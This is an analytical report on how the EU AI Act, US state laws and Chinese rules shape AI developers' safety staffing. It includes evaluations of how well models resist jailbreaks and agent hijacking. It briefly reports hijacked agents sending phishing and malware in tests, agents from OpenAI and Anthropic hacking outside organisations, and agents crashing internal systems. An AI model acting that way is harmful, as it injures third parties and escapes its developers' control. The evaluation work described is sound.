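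An efficient developer can fall below these thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek's newer models may have used more, and the European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

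### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The Act binds them whether or not they sign. When the Code came out in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

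Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position.

| Task in the Code | Staff it needs |
|---|---|
| Test for weapons, cyber, manipulation and loss-of-control risks | Evaluators with a PhD, three years' relevant experience or similar |
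| Bring in independent evaluators for models that pose new risks | Outside testers, and staff to give them access |
| Protect unreleased model weights from thieves, insiders and the model itself | Security engineers, including a team that responds to alerts |
| Send the AI Office a report on each new model, and update it at least every six months for the most capable ones | Evaluators, engineers and lawyers |
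| Report serious incidents, the worst within two days | Investigators and people on call |
| Assign responsibility for risk at every level | A board committee, a senior risk executive and auditors |

Measure 8.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money and compute to the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources must be "appropriate" for the risks, but the Code sets no minimum number of staff or share of compute or budget, so a company with twenty evaluators and a company with two hundred could both claim to comply.

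The measure could still matter, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions on risk and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The office could therefore ask for the staffing figures that companies refuse to give journalists, though it wouldn't have to publish them.

The Code also accepts as sufficient a management structure in which a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the company's risk management and doesn't also run research or product development. Google DeepMind signed the Code, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to appoint an executive risk officer. The company may have met the requirement in another way, which the Code allows.

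### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

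The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Much of the early compliance work has therefore concerned copyright.

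Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relied on a Euronews article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received safety requests after their agents hacked outside organisations. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission has not publicly mentioned the allocation of staff or compute.

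The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. The Commission isn't known to have fined anyone under its new powers over general-purpose models.

The possible fines are large enough to affect hiring. A developer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $138 million. By September, its 2026 revenue was high enough to raise that limit to about $1 billion. The 119 safety staff in Olson's count would cost at most $53 million a year in wages, so hiring more could be justified if it reduced even a modest chance of the maximum fine.

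### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted by METR. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. Meeting these duties takes people who can set danger thresholds, test models against them and defend the results, but the law sets no minimum team size.

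New York's law focuses on similar dangers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, these include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but 72 hours in New York. Both states allow 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Meeting these deadlines requires staff on call at weekends, though they could be the same people who already handle security breaches.

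Penalties under the RAISE Act can't exceed $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum would pay two or three of the Preparedness researchers OpenAI has advertised for. Penalties alone would give a large developer little reason to hire a big safety team, though a public finding that it had ignored its own framework could damage it more than the fine.

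Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. The bill would require annual audits, which would create work for outside auditors and for the developers' employees who collect evidence for them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had noted the lack of audits at Google DeepMind and Meta, so an audit law might require more changes at those companies. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have calculated that they could afford the audits more easily than smaller rivals.

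In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it creates jobs only if a company chooses to honour it.

### Content rules in China

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to remove illegal content promptly, adjust or retrain the model where necessary, and report the problem to the authorities. A company that offers a chatbot to the public normally must also pass a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator.

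The technical requirements for that assessment, first issued in February 2024, are unusually specific. Staff must check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political or social. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

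DeepSeek helped to draft the voluntary national standard that followed. It covers training data, models and assessments, but the Future of Life Institute found no mention of frontier risks in it. Alibaba helped to draft a binding standard that requires services to label AI-generated content both visibly and in hidden data. Since July 2026, separate rules have covered services that imitate people, such as companion apps. In a December 2025 draft of those rules, regulators wanted a person to take over a conversation when a user threatened suicide. To comply with that provision, companies would need counsellors or moderators working shifts rather than interpretability researchers.

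These requirements explain why content security comes first at a Chinese developer with only a few safety staff. If a model answers political questions badly, the company may be unable to launch it. The company faces no comparable launch requirement for a model that might help a chemist make a nerve agent. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published a governance framework that discusses misuse and loss of control, but it doesn't bind companies.

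The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It said their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, not "independent safety leadership". A developer can still do more than the law requires, as Z.ai did when it delayed GLM-5.3 for cyber testing.

### How many people the EU rules imply

The Code allows a rough estimate because the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time to design, run and analyse most model evaluations. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

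If five people work on each of the four risks for the full 20 days, assessing one model takes 400 working days (4 × 5 × 20), or 1.8 FTEs at 220 working days a year. A developer that released six models a year, each needing a complete assessment, would need about 11 FTEs. If each risk took ten people 40 days, the total would rise to about 44.

| Assumption | FTEs per model | FTEs for six models a year |
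|---|---|---|
| Five people for 20 days on each risk | 1.8 | 11 |
| Ten people for 40 days on each risk | 7.3 | 44 |

The lower result equals about 9%, and the higher about 37%, of the 119 safety staff in the outside count of Anthropic. Neither includes security, incident reports or safeguards, so meeting the full requirement takes more staff. But a developer can skip much of the process for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. A small lab that releases one frontier model a year might manage the tests with two to seven people.

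The only published estimate for an American law is far lower. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used several language models to estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply with a draft of the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At 2,000 hours per employee per year, compliance in the first year would take about 0.5 to 1.4 full-time employees.

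These are guesses by chatbots about a text that legislators have since changed, so they are weak evidence. Rinehart opposed the bill and had no obvious reason to choose a method that made its cost look low. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports that officials estimating the cost of California's privacy rules used an average of $56.40 an hour for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. At that rate, 2,810 hours would cost about $158,000, roughly half the lowest salary OpenAI was offering for one Preparedness researcher. Even ten times that amount would be a very small expense for a frontier developer.

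### Signs of compliance hiring

Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* of February 2026 is the clearest published evidence of a team organised around these laws. It explains how the company meets its duties under California and EU law. An "AI Incident Commander" takes charge of a possible serious incident, assembles specialists and reports to the authorities by the legal deadline. The framework doesn't state whether Anthropic hired anyone for this role or added it to an existing employee's duties.

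OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had response leads and on-call staff for safety incidents, but no written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for acceptable risk. Z.ai said that it had such a policy and would notify the regulator. A legal duty to report can therefore lead a company that does little other safety work to adopt a reporting procedure.

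The laws also affected what companies published. As the EU and American deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks or updated existing ones. These frameworks are better evidence of policy and legal work than of larger research teams.

At xAI, the law seems to have prompted some safety testing but no lasting safety team. The company signed the safety chapter and published its final framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began. In his lawsuit, Devin Kim claims that an executive misrepresented a model that month to avoid tests required by European law. If so, people at xAI knew about the legal duty and considered it a burden. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which gives xAI a stronger reason to employ the image-safety staff it lacked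 a year earlier.

### Mistral's low score

Mistral is based in the EU and came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, but this is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that strict regulation produces safety investment. The AI Act covers every company that offers its models in the EU, so Mistral has no more duties under it than OpenAI or Google. The institute also stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the AI Office could enforce the rules.

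Mistral may have done more than it has published. Signatories to the Code must give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only when it helps assess or reduce systemic risk. They don't have to publish anything if all their models are about as safe as earlier ones that passed the full process. Smaller companies can use simplified procedures. Mistral also isn't known to have disclosed how much compute it used to train its latest models, so outsiders can't tell whether all of them are above the EU's threshold.

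A private framework wouldn't fulfill the promise Mistral made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, where it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish one. Mistral wasn't among the twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks. A private framework also wouldn't explain why Mistral's model did so badly on tests of refusals.

The views of Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, are a better explanation. He has argued that large companies exaggerate existential risk to obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors, though he has also called the AI Act "workable". A company whose leader thinks this way would probably do little more than the law clearly requires. The next year will be a better test of the law. If the AI Office questions Mistral and the company then publishes a framework or names a safety team, regulation will have had an effect that Mensch's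 beliefs can't explain.

### Safety teams that came before the laws

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023, and Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework that September. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by 39% the same year. The EU AI Act didn't become law until 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in 2026.

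Companies can hire in anticipation of a law, and EU legislators were already debating rules for general-purpose models in 2023. OpenAI was lobbying at the time to keep models such as GPT-4 free of strict obligations. It may have hoped that a prominent safety team would persuade legislators that such obligations were unnecessary. But anticipation of regulation can't explain the safety research that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did earlier, when no government had proposed serious rules for their models.

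The labs also influenced the rules. The risk levels, model tests and security measures in the Code resemble those already in the labs' voluntary frameworks. A developer that helped to invent these methods needs fewer new staff to comply than a competitor that never adopted them. The laws should therefore add most to safety staffing at companies that had done little, provided that the laws apply to them and are enforced.

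### Does compliance add to research or displace it?

Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that a legal minimum protects careful companies. He says a company that takes time over safety currently loses ground to competitors that don't, but would not if they all had to run the same tests. This argument is strongest for testing and security, which the laws cover. A company could still cut its interpretability team without breaking those laws.

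Compliance could displace other safety work by taking up the time of people who are hard to replace. Lawyers can write most of an incident report, but the evaluators the Code describes have the same qualifications as safety researchers. Regulators also recruit from this group. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute as a model because it had hired staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

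The publication record shows no clear displacement so far. Anthropic published more safety research in 2025 than in 2024 and OpenAI published less, although both companies signed the Code. Any effect of laws that began to apply in 2025 and 2026 might not be visible yet.

Compliance work is more likely to displace other safety work at a small developer. If two safety staff have to spend all their time on reports and audits, a lab with 200 safety staff loses 1% of their working time, while a lab with ten loses 20%, unless it hires replacements.

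## Can later developers rely on the leaders' published safety research?

Later developers can copy many of the leaders' safety methods, but they still have to test, monitor and secure their own models. A developer that reaches a capability level some months after the leaders (a "fast follower") may therefore need fewer safety researchers. Tests of followers' models give mixed results. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 resisted jailbreaks as well as Claude in one comparison, while xAI's Grok 4.5 failed to resist attacks that took little effort and that other developers already knew how to stop.

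### A simple spillover model

Economists say that research has spillovers when companies that didn't pay for it can use it. Suppose a company's effective safety is

S = e + bE

where e is its own safety spending, E is what all other developers spend, and b is the fraction of their spending that also helps this company. If b were 1, a dollar spent by Anthropic would protect DeepSeek's models as well as a dollar spent by DeepSeek.

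Each extra dollar of safety usually prevents less damage than the one before. Suppose each extra dollar saves a follower more than a dollar until S reaches $50 million a year, and less after that. (A benefit of 50 ln S, in millions, works this way because its slope, 50/S, falls to 1 when S is 50.) The follower should then spend 50 − bE million dollars, or nothing if that is negative. The next table assumes that the other developers spend $200 million.

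| b | Help from others | Follower's best own spending | Effective safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| 0.2 | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| 0.25 | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| 0.5 | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |

The follower's best choice is to spend nothing once b reaches 0.25. If the others raised their spending to $500 million, it could stop spending once b reached 0.1. The gap in spending can therefore widen even if the follower cares about safety as much as before.

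This version treats all safety work as interchangeable, which is a serious flaw. Suppose the other developers spend $120 million on research, half of it useful to the follower, and $80 million on protecting their own models, which doesn't help the follower. The follower gets $60 million of help from $200 million of spending, so b averages 0.3 and by the formula it should spend nothing. But if it needs $25 million of research and $25 million of work on its own model, it can skip only the research. A sensible free-rider would have few researchers and a full team of testers and investigators.

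Copying published safety research also takes staff to read the papers, choose the methods that work and adapt them to a different model. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity, and xAI, with four safety staff in 2025, can't have had much of it.

### Which safety work transfers

| Safety work | What a follower can copy | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Nearly everything | Prepare data and train its own model |
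| Public test sets | Questions and scoring rules | Run the tests and add new attacks |
| Guard models | Designs, and some finished models | Set its own rules and pay to run the guard |
| Dangerous-capability tests of one model | The method | Repeat the tests for each new model |
| Monitoring of users | General advice | Watch its own traffic and investigate abuse |
| Security | Standards and software | Protect its own weights and computers |
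| Incident response | Lessons, if others disclose them | Contain and repair its own failures |

Training methods have kept improving. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, noted that prompt-injection attacks had become less successful. It also described how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring. A later developer can copy this approach from a paper, but it needs its own staff to do the monitoring.

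Test sets are easy to reuse. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the Institute of Foundation Models reports running each of its new models through 88 safety tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, graded each model's 16,458 answers. The institute also ran Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same tasks for comparison. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines public tests into grades for the risks in the EU's Code of Practice, so even a small company could check its own models.

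A good score on an old test can mislead, though, because a new model may resist every known attack and still have other weaknesses. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found shared tests of agent hijacking useful but warned that testers must keep adapting their attacks.

Chinese developers seldom publish safety test results for particular models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine large Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026 and found safety results for 31 (3.6%), according to Arab48. Only nine models had results by launch. SemiAnalysis counted each size and version separately, which lowers the percentage, and it warned that companies may test models without publishing the results. DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and attack tests.

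Companies can learn from each other's incidents only if the companies involved disclose them. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville found Chinese technical papers that describe agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems, but none that reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. Z.ai published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases.

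### What followers have borrowed

Followers' technical reports and model cards from 2023 to 2025 name many of the methods and tests they used.

| Developer | Published work it used | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic's constitutional AI; six public test sets for R1 | Its own test questions and a filter on its service |
| Alibaba | Public test sets, including one from OpenAI, for Qwen3Guard | A "controversial" label and checks on unfinished answers |
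| Z.ai | SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions from Tsinghua University | Little in the GLM-4.5 report itself |
| Moonshot | Automated attacks from the open-source tool Promptfoo | A comparison with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models |
| xAI | MASK, AgentHarm and other public tests for Grok 4 | Numerical limits, and filters for biological and chemical weapons |
| Mistral | Meta's use of written safety instructions for Llama 2 | A check on 175 unsafe prompts |

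DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI shows why a citation is weak evidence of safety work. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 to make models less harmful. It replaces much of the human labelling by having a model judge answers against written principles. DeepSeek's V3 report cites the method to explain how the model judged its own answers to open-ended questions, a process that can improve the answers' general quality as well as their safety.

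Many of the tests that later developers borrow came from outside the leading labs. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to create AgentHarm, for example, and academics wrote SafetyBench. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped publishing, later developers would still have plenty of free tests, but they would lose more of the research on training and safeguards.

### Government tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

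In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

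According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of through the companies' services, so the results leave out the effect of DeepSeek's filter. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the findings to announce that "American AI dominates". Still, political bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Cisco, which sells security products, had found a similar weakness in early 2025. SecurityWeek reported that Cisco's automated attacks worked on R1 for all 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public test, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1. The success rate for the other models ranged from 36% to 96%, so at least one was nearly as weak as R1.

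The evidence on Moonshot is less complete. CAISI published results on the capabilities and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, but none on jailbreaks. According to the automated digest *Kimi K2.5*, researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions later found that Kimi K2.5 refused fewer dangerous requests than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar abilities. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so its fellows' involvement calls for some caution.

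*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from writing exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) or attacking a simulated company network. Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. On average it completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so these figures compare the models' skills, not their safeguards.

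Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on familiar attacks. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks without openly malicious wording, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. This is consistent with Z.ai having trained the model against known attacks but done less work on dangerous requests that look harmless.

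### Independent tests in 2026

Three other groups have compared followers with leaders. *aiXamine* (2026), from researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, measures resistance to three types of jailbreak, including one that keeps rewriting its prompt until it succeeds. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* comes from a company that sells security products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field such as biology.

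| Test | Followers | Leading labs |
|---|---|---|
| aiXamine, resistance to jailbreaks out of 100 | Qwen3.5-27B 99.5, Grok 4.1 78.1, DeepSeek R1 51.8 | Claude 4.5 98.5, GPT-5 90.2, Gemini 3 70.4 |
| F5 Labs, security score in May 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B 77.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 98.3, GPT-5.5 65.4 |
| FAR.AI, cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5: $58 for every field tested | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: over $14,000; Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300 |

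Qwen's results are the best evidence that a follower can catch up on a well-studied problem. The one-point difference from Claude means little, but Qwen was far ahead of Gemini. Qwen3.5-27B also achieved its score as an open-weight model.

Known defences can also go out of date. The three Qwen3.5 models that F5 lists lost 11 to 18 security points from one edition to the next, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano lost 17. Published weights don't change, so F5 had probably made its test harder. xAI's drop seems to come from the model itself. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* reported that the successor to Grok 4.3 was the most capable xAI model it had tested but scored 45.2 for security, down from 70.3.

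FAR.AI found that every weakness it identified belongs to a class of attack with a known defence, which other developers already use and have described publicly. Gemini's result is hard to blame on a lack of research, because Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of its own. Besides having the research, a company has to build the protections into its product, run them and accept that they will wrongly refuse some questions.

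The Future of Life Institute's grades show a similar split. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- for current harms, a domain that includes public benchmark results, ahead of Meta's D-. Both companies received an F for risk assessment, which covers tests of a company's own flagship model. Mistral failed in both domains, so it has apparently made little use even of the work it could copy.

### Free-riding or indifference

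Safety researchers often publish because they want competitors to copy them. A disaster caused by one company's model could hurt people who never used it and bring lawsuits or strict rules for the whole industry. Sharing a defence costs little once someone has developed it, and having twelve companies develop it separately would be wasteful. When b is 0.5 in the example above, the follower spends nothing and still gets twice the protection it would have paid for. FAR.AI has used this reasoning to write a minimum standard made up only of defences that developers already use.

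The argument against relying on the leaders' published research is that borrowed methods can hide a developer's neglect of other safety work. A buyer who saw only the jailbreak scores might think Alibaba's safety work equal to Anthropic's, even though Alibaba has published no biological or cyber tests for its flagship model.

A company may have few safety researchers because it free-rides on other developers' published research or because it is indifferent to safety. A free-rider still wants good protection, so its models should do well wherever copying is enough, while an indifferent company's models would fail even there. On jailbreaks, Alibaba looks more like a free-rider, and xAI and Mistral look closer to indifferent. DeepSeek is harder to classify because most of the evidence concerns its 2025 models.

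### If leaders publish less or followers catch up

If the leaders became more secretive and b fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the follower in the example would lose $80 million of help. It would have to start spending $30 million a year to reach its target of 50. Until it had hired people, its effective safety would be 20, a fifth of what it had before.

Catching up would also give followers less time to adopt the leaders' defences. Suppose the leaders take six months to develop and publish a defence against a new danger. A developer eight months behind would have the defence two months before needing it, but one four months behind would have to delay its release, build its own defence or release its model unprotected. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, released that June, matched the general ability of a model from six months earlier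 and the cyber ability of one from four months earlier. Followers may therefore have the least time in cybersecurity, where CAISI found that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to write exploits.

Followers can also learn from the leaders' models directly through distillation, which means training on another model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which was arguing for tougher measures against distillation, claimed that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A distilled model doesn't come with the original's filters and monitoring. Yet some of the original's safety may carry over, because a model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples of them to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weaker cyber skills.

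A smaller lead could reduce the leaders' own safety work too. Dario Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If the leaders respond to closer competition by spending less time on safety, followers will have less new research to copy.
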